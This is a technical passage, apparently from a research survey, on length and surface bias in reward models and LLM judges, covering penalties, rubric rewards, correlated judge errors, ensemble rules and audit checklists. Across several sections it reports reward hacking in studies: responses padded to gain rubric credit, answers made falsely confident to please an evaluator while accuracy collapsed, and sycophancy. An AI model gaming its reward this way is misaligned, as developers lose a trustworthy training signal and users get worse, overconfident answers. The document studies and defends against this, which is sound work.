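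The penalty was also a fixed amount, not based on an estimate of the reward model's own bias. Skywork-Llama-8B had already penalised padding in the GSM8K test, so the penalty may have strengthened a bias against long answers instead of removing a bias towards them. The experiment is still a fair test of subtracting a length penalty without first measuring the bias, as many developers do, but it is weaker evidence about corrections fitted to a particular reward model.

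*Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) also links length penalties to lost accuracy. It trained reasoning models with penalties of three strengths. Stronger penalties shortened answers faster but lowered accuracy more for the same reduction in length. Early in training, shorter answers were more often correct, so the penalty and the reward for correctness both favoured shorter answers. That correlation weakened as training continued under the same penalty, so a developer who measured it only at the start would have been relying on an outdated figure.

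A length penalty might also increase sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 responses from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged every poster to be at fault. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post, so a length penalty would favour them. When the researchers asked the models for a plain yes-or-no verdict, they found no reliable link between sycophancy and length, so the effect may depend on how the question is put. In the training run, the measure of sycophancy did not change significantly.

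### Length growth under rubric-based rewards

Responses can get longer during training even when no part of the reward refers to length. For open-ended questions, some developers give an LLM judge a list of weighted criteria, called a rubric, and reward the weighted share that a response meets. A rubric for the train question might give 5 points for the correct total, 2 for explaining half price and 1 for mentioning railcards. The 20-word correct answer meets only the first criterion and scores 5/8. Adding a sentence on half price and another on railcards raises the score to 8/8. The rubric has no penalty for extra words, so a longer answer can gain points but not lose any.

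Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with rewards of this kind. They compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Responses grew in every run:

| Judge used in training | Medical responses | Science responses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.1 times as long | 2.4 times as long |
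| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.8 times as long | 1.6 times as long |

The weak judge often gave credit by mistake. In the medical run, three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly awarded credit early in training, and 65% by the end. The trained model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the training reward kept rising. With the stronger judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score held up.

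A better judge therefore slowed the growth in length but didn't solve the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three strong models compare the trained model with the original on medical questions. The three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

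The rubrics are the likely explanation. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, and under 9% concerned errors or unwanted content. For a given prompt, longer responses generally met more of the presence criteria (a correlation of 0.53), but length had almost no correlation with meeting the other criteria. The training run included no rubrics with a different balance, so this is evidence of an association only.

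The judges' instructions are also a reason to discount the verdicts given without the rubric. They said that a response listing many items with several mistakes should score lower than a short accurate one. That standard is sensible, but it made the judges more likely to prefer the shorter original. No people rated these pairs, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

If length caused the decline in quality, shortening the answers should reverse it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this in another rubric-based setting with a variant whose responses were 42% shorter, but measured appropriateness didn't recover. Reweighting the criteria didn't help either, and left appropriateness at 25.3, compared with 54.1 for the untrained model. A larger KL penalty restored appropriateness, but only because the model barely learned anything. In these runs, the answers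 grew longer because the reward favoured adding content, so a length correction would have hidden the extra length without fixing its cause.

Leaving length uncontrolled isn't safe either. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), responses grew without limit when the researchers removed the length penalty from their rubric-based reward. Under plain GRPO, without the rubric, responses shrank almost to nothing. The full method, with both the rubric and the penalty, kept length stable. A length penalty can evidently stop responses from growing without limit, but stable length doesn't show that the answers are good.

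### Published corrections under selection

Lamparth and colleagues re-tested two published corrections, the local regression by Huang and colleagues and the projection by Fein and colleagues, with best-of-N sampling on five reward models. Lamparth and Fein are joint first authors of the projection paper, so this was partly a test of their own method.

On AlpacaEval, the regression almost eliminated the pooled correlation between length and reward, but not the correlation within prompts. All four newer reward models ended up with a negative correlation within prompts, and in three of them it was stronger than before the correction. On GSM8K, all five models ended up with a positive correlation, and it was stronger than before in the four newer ones.

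The opposite signs probably reflect differences between prompts. Hard maths problems tend to have long solutions and low rewards, so across problems reward falls with length. A regression fitted to that pattern adds points to long answers, including those to easy problems. Among open-ended instructions, those that call for long answers may instead earn higher rewards.

The harm to the selected answers was more limited. The regression lowered the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval in two cases and raised it in two others. It also lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on GSM8K. Lamparth and colleagues count two of these results as clear failures. They didn't measure confidence or sycophancy in the selected answers, so they can't say whether the failures were overcorrection or substitution. The projection did better, and performance on AlpacaEval declined only for AllenAI-Llama-8B.

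They then surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. In five, including the two they had re-tested, true reward fell in at least one setting. Twelve others measured the trained or selected responses and reported an improvement, but didn't report how a stated list of other features changed. The remaining 13 didn't measure true reward after optimisation. None measured confidence after optimisation, although a penalty on length is likely to discourage hedging.

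The survey shows a gap in the evidence, not 30 failures. Many of the twelve reported improvements may be real, but the results of those papers don't distinguish a clean success from one that made the model more overconfident. They also don't rule out harmful substitution if the judge or benchmark that found the improvement is itself biased.

### A checklist

Lamparth and colleagues turn their results into recommendations for anyone who claims to have removed a bias. The list below adds some practical details.

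1. **Optimise with and without the correction.** Use the same starting model, prompts and amount of optimisation for both. Best-of-N is the cheaper option, but it can only select responses that the starting model already writes. A short reinforcement-learning run can move further, and saving the model at intervals will show whether quality peaked early, as it did in the HealthBench results.

2. **Measure features the correction didn't target.** Track at least length, stated confidence and sycophancy, and preferably formatting and hedging too. Report the direction and size of each change. An average can stay the same while the responses change, for instance if half become much longer and half much shorter, so plot the distribution as well.

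3. **Measure quality with something other than the corrected signal.** Exact answers are best. If the task needs a judge, its instructions should differ from those behind the reward. Include free-form questions, since multiple-choice accuracy didn't reveal the damage in the training run.

4. **Fit and check the correction within prompts.** GRPO, like best-of-N, compares responses to the same prompt.

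5. **Report the spread of rewards.** Give the standard deviation on a fixed set of responses before and after the correction. If it has changed, rescale the corrected rewards and repeat the test, to separate the effect of the correction from a change in the effective β.

6. **Try partial corrections.** If quality falls, repeat the test at, say, a quarter, half and three quarters of the full strength. If one of these beats no correction at all, the full correction went too far. If none does, the feature probably carried information about quality that the correction removed.

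7. **Repeat the test with a second starting model and a second audit set.** The starting models should come from different families. The audit sets should have different kinds of labels, such as one from people and one from an LLM judge. Publish each result separately, because an average could hide a failure in one of them.

8. **Decide in advance what counts as a change.** A common rule is to ignore changes smaller than 1.96 standard errors, which gives each unaffected feature a 5% chance of a false alarm. With five independent features, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. Lamparth and colleagues accept this because they would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a substitution.

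9. **Limit the claim to the features measured.** Correcting length and confidence together may only redirect the model to a third feature that nobody tracked. The most a developer can report is that no substitution occurred among the listed features, for the starting models and the amount of optimisation tested.

The checklist comes from theory and a few experiments. The only full training run used one 3-billion-parameter model and one reward model, with TriviaQA accuracy as a proxy for true reward. Larger models may respond differently to a length penalty. Partly informative features such as length also may not count as spurious under the classification, so a correction for overconfidence that made answers needlessly long could still pass as a clean success. A developer should therefore track length after every correction, including those aimed at something else.

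## Combining several signals

A developer who can't fully correct one signal may combine several, hoping that each will make up for the others' errors. Averaging reduces errors that are independent across signals, but it doesn't remove a bias that they all share.

### Averaging with a shared bias

Suppose signal i gives a response the score

sᵢ = q + b + nᵢ.

Here q is the response's quality, with a variance of 1. The length term b has a variance of 0.5 and is the same for every signal. The signal's own noise, nᵢ, has a variance of 1. If the parts are uncorrelated, averaging k signals leaves q and b unchanged and divides the variance of the noise by k. The average's correlation with quality is then

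1/√(1 + 0.5 + 1/k).

| Signals averaged | Correlation with quality | Length's share of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.74 | 60% |
| 9 | 0.79 | 82% |
| Unlimited | 0.82 | 100% |

Averaging also makes selection more effective at finding long responses. If a developer keeps the best of 16 responses, the winner's expected quality is 1.12 above average with one signal and 1.39 above average with nine. Its expected gain in length rises from 0.56 to 0.70, which is half the gain in quality in both cases.

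In the previous section's Gaussian model of training, the length term rises by 0.5/β whether the reward averages one signal or nine. Adding signals reduces only how much the trained model exploits each signal's own noise.

Biases of opposite sign cancel when signals are averaged. If five of the nine signals favour length and four penalise it equally, only a ninth of the length term remains, and the average's correlation with quality rises to 0.95. If a developer then corrects only the five that favour length, each of those signals improves, but the average's correlation falls to 0.91 because nothing offsets the four that penalise length. A developer should therefore test a correction on the combination as well as on the individual signal. Cancellation may also fail on new data, since several reward models penalised length in one test and favoured it in another.

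### The effective number of votes

The same reasoning applies to shared errors of any cause. Let the errors of k signals each have variance σ², and let φ be the average correlation between the errors of two signals. The variance of the average error is

[kσ² + k(k − 1)φσ²]/k² = σ²[1 + (k − 1)φ]/k.

With n independent signals it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

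n = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ).

As k grows, this approaches 1/φ. In the model above, the length term makes up a third of each signal's error variance, so φ is 1/3. Nine signals then count as 2.45 votes, and adding more can never raise the total above three.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured φ, the correlation between judges' errors, for nine LLM judges from seven model families. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority label from 100 people. The average φ was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

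Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for items on which the judges disagreed. However, independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimous and wrong. The panel was right 72.0% of the time overall, and its best member 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although a developer would need labelled data to identify that judge.

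The comparison with nine independent votes is a little unfair. When Kohli drew ten human labels per item independently, they counted as only 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, because people also tend to disagree with the majority on the same ambiguous items. The judges still fall well short of that. Their deficit was also hard to reduce. Rewording the prompt changed almost nothing, asking the judges to reason first raised the correlation to 0.456, and keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the count to 1.93 votes. The three most correlated pairs all came from different companies.

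Adding more judges didn't help either. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used 32 judges on the same kinds of task and found that they provided 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. Choosing judges that made different errors was more useful. In panels of five and seven, replacing at most two of the most accurate judges with less accurate ones made the panel's errors more diverse and raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points.

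Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a higher count of independent votes on a different task, choosing the better of two responses (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*). Their ten judges were five open-weight models, each with two prompt formats. The mean correlation between judges was 0.206, so the ten counted as 3.51 independent votes. Three frontier models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were far more accurate but had a correlation of 0.56, so they counted as only 1.41 votes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models share more of their errors.

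A panel made by sampling one judge repeatedly is the least independent kind. In their study of judge upgrades, Yang and colleagues sampled the same judge several times and took the majority verdict. Going from one vote to five raised one Qwen3 judge's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

| Panel | Judges or samples | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.391 | 2.18 |
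| Kohli, response pairs | 9 | 0.440 | 1.99 |
| Hossain and colleagues, open-weight judges | 10 | 0.206 | 3.51 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier judges | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Yang and colleagues, one MiniMax judge | 5 | 0.664 to 0.706 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| Yang and colleagues, one Qwen3 judge | 5 | 0.944 to 0.972 | 1.0 |

A panel with more effective votes isn't necessarily more accurate. If the noise in the opening model had a variance of 4 instead of 1, φ would fall to 0.11 and nine signals would count as 4.8 votes instead of 2.45, but the error variance of their average would rise from 0.61 to 0.94. Noisier judges look more independent because each judge's noise is independent of the others'. Hossain and colleagues found a similar pattern when they combined six frontier judges with five open-weight ones. The mixed panel had 3.83 effective votes and was right 91.5% of the time, while the three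 frontier judges had 1.41 and were right 93.3% of the time.

The count matters most when a developer treats each vote as separate evidence. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 response pairs and tested whether the judges significantly preferred one side. On one category of prompts, they got a significant result in 79% of draws when they counted every vote as independent, and in 52% when they counted each pair once.

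### How much of this is surface bias

None of these correlations isolates length, formatting, tone or fluency. Kohli's main test has no rival answers that could differ in length or layout, so most of the shared errors probably have other causes. One is a shared tendency to see contradictions, which accounted for 51% of the mistaken verdicts on items that every judge got wrong. The result suggests that even without surface bias, the judges' errors would be far from independent.

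Surface features could have more influence in the tests on response pairs, but neither study separated errors that favoured the longer response from other errors. Yang and colleagues measured verbosity bias in the same judges they used for repeated voting, but didn't check whether the repeated errors occurred on pairs where the worse response was longer.

The benefit of correcting for length depends heavily on the missing figure, which is the share of the judges' shared error variance that length causes. Nine judges with φ = 0.391 are worth 2.18 independent votes. Removing the effect of length would raise that to only 2.50 if length caused a quarter of the shared error variance, but to nine if it caused all of it.

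### What happens under optimisation

Training against combined signals gives better evidence that they share surface biases. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) built ensembles of five reward models from the T5 family. In some ensembles the models had different random seeds for pretraining, and in others only the fine-tuning seeds differed. Averaging the models' scores improved selection among sampled summaries. With the largest reward models, the selected summaries beat ordinary ones 85.3% of the time when a single model chose them, 87.3% with an ensemble whose models shared a pretraining seed, and 90% with one whose models didn't. The evaluator was a bigger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some biases too, but a separate LLM judge also favoured the ensembles.

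Reinforcement learning then exploited biases that the ensemble members shared. Summaries doubled in length when the researchers trained a model against the ensemble whose members differed in pretraining. When the reward was for helpful conversation, roughly 50% of the model's answers were in list format, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so a simple skew in the labels doesn't explain why the reward models scored them higher. The reward models were pretrained on different samples of the same corpus, which is a plausible cause of the shared bias, though the study didn't test this.

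Penalising disagreement between the five models didn't solve the problem, because all of them had learned to score such responses highly. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that models in an ensemble extrapolate in the same direction when responses are far from the training data.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026) got a similar result with LLM judges. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on school maths, rewarding it according to the probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had begun to repeat its final answer and insist that it was the only logical conclusion. Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training.

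Outside information largely prevented the collapse. With a single evaluator, there was only a slight decline when 1% of the evaluation prompts included the true answer. This is one set of runs on one task, but it is unusually relevant because the trained model's answers were falsely confident, and confidence is a surface feature that most of the evaluators apparently rewarded.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why more evaluators can't replace such information. Disagreement between signals depends only on the parts of their errors that differ. If an error shared by all the signals were counted as quality instead, every score would stay the same. In the opening model, the scores would look the same if quality had a variance of 1.5 and there were no length bias, so no calculation on the scores alone can distinguish the two cases.

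### Modelling the shared bias

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) offers the most developed reply. Its method treats judges' scores as arising from a hidden quality factor and hidden confounders, and tries to separate them without labels. It can do so only when the judges differ in how strongly they respond to the confounder. If half the signals in the opening model favoured length and half penalised it, two signals with the same bias would have a covariance of 1.5 and two with opposite biases would have a covariance of 0.5. That difference would reveal a second factor. If all nine signals had the same bias, every pair would have the same covariance, and the method could not distinguish length from quality.

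The version for numerical scores, CARE-SVD, starts from the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ of the judges' scores and splits it into two parts:

Σ⁻¹ = S − L.

S is sparse and represents direct links between particular judges. L has low rank and represents the few hidden factors that affect many judges. CARE-SVD treats the strongest factor in L as quality and weights the judges accordingly. A second version, CARE-Tensor, uses patterns among three groups of judges and suits yes-or-no labels and preferences.

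On six scoring datasets, CARE-SVD had a lower average error than every rival method. The headline gain of 26.8% is a comparison with majority voting on the UltraFeedback dataset. Compared with plain averaging there, the gain was 9%. The accuracies for classification and preference, in percent, were more mixed:

| Dataset | Averaging | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 55.1 | 58.0 | 56.4 |
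| CivilComments | 69.0 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
| PKU-Better | 72.6 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| PKU-Safer | 71.7 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| SHP | 63.4 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Summarize | 68.3 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

CARE-Tensor beat averaging every time, while CARE-SVD lost to it on half the datasets.

In the scores given to peer reviews, one factor that CARE-SVD classed as a confounder correlated at 0.49 with review length. Adding superficial emoji or formatting to responses moved the combined score by 0.375 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.506 for an average of the scores. Adding a fake citation moved it by 0.233 points, compared with 0.325. The method therefore reduced these biases by about a quarter relative to averaging. Part of the reduction might only reflect a combined score that varies less in general. Measuring how much it moves when quality really changes could check this.

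CARE-SVD's main weakness is its assumption that quality is the strongest shared factor. This could easily fail when responses have similar quality but very different lengths, and CARE-SVD would then keep the length factor and discard quality as a confounder. For such cases, Zhao and colleagues propose checking the factors against a small set of human ratings.

### Averages, minimums, agreement and escalation

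A developer can also change the rule that combines the scores. For the three answers about train fares, two signals add three points per 100 words, and a third has no length bias.

| Signal or rule | Short correct | Long correct | Long wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each biased signal | 2.6 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| Unbiased signal | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of all three | 2.4 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Minimum of all three | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

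Averaging the three signals gives the long wrong answer and the short correct one the same score, and a majority vote picks the wrong one. Taking the minimum ranks them correctly, because one signal without the bias is enough to keep a bad answer's score low. The minimum would also fail if all three signals shared the bias. If any signal penalised length, the minimum would keep that bias, where an average might have cancelled it.

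Taking the minimum of several reward models' scores only makes sense when the scores share a scale. Otherwise, the arbitrary offset that each model gives a prompt would decide which score is lowest. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss that kept these offsets near zero. Even then, the minimum did worse overall than the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation, though the differences were generally small.

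Afrin and Shihab compared six rules for choosing the best of 32 answers to school maths problems, using five evaluators. Taking the plain mean of the evaluators' scores picked a correct answer on 10.0% of prompts. Taking the minimum score, penalising disagreement and weighting evaluators by their error covariance each reached 10.8%, while CARE-SVD reached 9.2% and the best single evaluator 7.5%. None of these differed reliably from the mean. A perfect selector would have reached 36.7%. The answers came from a very small model that was right only 3% of the time, so the test could have missed a moderate advantage.

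**Requiring judges to agree** is a popular way to filter training data, but a bias they share can increase the error rate of the pairs that are kept. Suppose 10% of response pairs contain a long wrong answer that fools every judge, and each judge errs independently on 10% of the rest. A single judge is wrong 19% of the time. If three judges must agree, they keep 76% of the pairs, and 13% of those have the wrong label. If nine must agree, they keep 45%, and 22% of those are wrong. Requiring more judges to agree discards more of the sound pairs, while the misleading ones always pass. A majority vote of the nine would be wrong on 10% of all pairs.

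Real judges are rarely this uniform, and agreement did identify the more reliable verdicts in Kohli's data. Hossain and colleagues found that the best rule for combining verdicts depends on how the judges' errors overlap. Discounting agreement between correlated judges helped when most judges shared an error, while counting support from outside a small group helped when the errors were concentrated in that group. They recommend using a small trusted sample to choose the rule. On eight factuality datasets, the rule chosen this way was always an ordinary majority vote.

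**Escalation** uses a cheap signal for cases where its confidence is high and sends the rest to a more expensive one. This saves money if the cheap signal is often right, but it improves on the expensive signal's accuracy only if the cheap signal is right on some cases that the expensive one gets wrong. If both favour longer answers, the cheap signal may assign high confidence to a long wrong answer, which is then never escalated. A developer can detect this by also escalating a random sample of high-confidence cases and having people check them.

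### Different kinds of signal

Errors might be more independent across different kinds of signals than across nine judges. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this idea with classifiers that return probabilities over a fixed set of answers rather than text. They compared two of these classifiers, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive LLM judges on 5,003 judgements that people had also made.

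The researchers compared Jev's 84 most confident errors on rating scales with the LLM judges' verdicts on the same items. The judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Some of these errors are debatable, because the human raters had usually disagreed. Jev and the judges also tended to give lower ratings than people did, possibly because the written criteria left out conventions that the human raters knew.

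Shared errors limited the gains from escalation. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to an inexpensive LLM judge never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even with the threshold chosen in hindsight. But escalation could match the best LLM judge for less than half its cost on seven of the nine datasets. An activation probe differs more from an LLM judge than either classifier does, and the Decider is itself a fine-tuned language model.

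There is less evidence on combining probes with other signals. McKenzie and colleagues combined a probe with an LLM monitor and noted that this should help if their errors are sufficiently uncorrelated, but they stated this as a condition, not a measured result. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) compared several signals for predicting a language model's sensitivity to shortcuts in physics problems. A probe on hidden states had an AUROC of 0.760, and a classifier using features from outside the activations had 0.705. Combining them raised the AUROC to 0.772, but at a 10% false alarm rate the combination missed 71.4% of cases, the same as the probe alone, and its probabilities were less well calibrated. An LLM judge scored 0.480, so including it would probably have added mostly noise.

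Confidence estimates can complement each other, within limits. Semantic entropy is zero whenever all the sampled answers mean the same thing, and *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) found that this happened for 39% to 99% of hallucinated answers, depending on the dataset. In these cases, a score based on token probabilities was typically higher for hallucinated answers than for correct ones on six of seven datasets. But 21% to 56% of the hallucinations scored below the median for correct answers, compared with the 50% expected from a score with no information. The token score therefore helped on some datasets but was useless on at least one.

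None of these studies isolates surface features, and none reports the correlation between a probe's errors and a judge's errors on the same responses, before or after adjusting for length. It is therefore an open question whether a probe would catch the long wrong answers that mislead a judge, though this would not be difficult to test.

### A joint audit

A developer can answer it for a particular system by scoring one set of responses with every signal and comparing the errors.

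1. **Choose responses with trustworthy labels.** Each prompt needs several responses that vary in length, formatting and tone. The labels should come from exact checks or from people. A deception probe and a judge of correctness have different targets, so the set should include cases where the targets coincide, such as wrong answers that a model gave under instructions to mislead and correct answers that it gave honestly.

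2. **Calculate each signal's errors.** Reverse the scores of any signal for which high means bad. Subtract each prompt's average from the scores and the labels, to keep differences between prompts out of the result. Then regress each signal's scores on the labels and treat what remains as its error.

3. **Correlate the errors.** Report the correlation for every pair of signals along with the effective number of votes. An average alone could hide a group of three near-identical judges.

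4. **Adjust for one feature at a time.** If φ is the correlation between two signals' errors, and r₁ and r₂ are the errors' correlations with length, the correlation after adjusting for length is

(φ − r₁r₂)/√((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

The table applies the formula to three invented pairs of signals.

| Pair | r₁ | r₂ | φ before | φ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both favour length | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
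| Neither responds much to length | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Opposite length biases | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Adjusting for length lowers the correlation between the errors of the pair that favours length, but most of their shared error has another cause. The same adjustment raises the correlation for the pair with opposite biases. Those two signals looked nearly independent because their length biases masked other errors they shared, which correcting both signals for length would expose. After testing each feature separately, the developer should adjust for all of them together, because long responses also tend to have more formatting and the separate changes in correlation won't sum to the combined change.

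5. **Confirm the result with rewrites.** For signals that can score rewritten text, change only the length and correlate the changes in score across signals. This measures shared sensitivity directly, while the adjustment shows only an association.

6. **Test the labels.** In the opening model, random label noise with a variance of 0.5 would raise the measured φ from 0.33 to 0.45, because every signal would appear to make the same mistakes. Labels that contained the same length bonus, a mutual bias, would lower it to zero, and nine signals with an identical bias would pass as independent. Afrin and Shihab show that two sets of labels with independent errors can remove the effect of random noise. They can't help if both sets favour long responses.

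7. **Compare the combinations.** Run best-of-N with the best single signal, the plain average and any other rule under consideration, before and after correcting each signal. Choose the best single signal on separate data. Measure the winners' correctness, length, formatting and tone, and resample the prompts to get an interval for each difference. If a combination raises accuracy but also lengthens the winners, compare it with a combination in which one signal has no measurable response to length.
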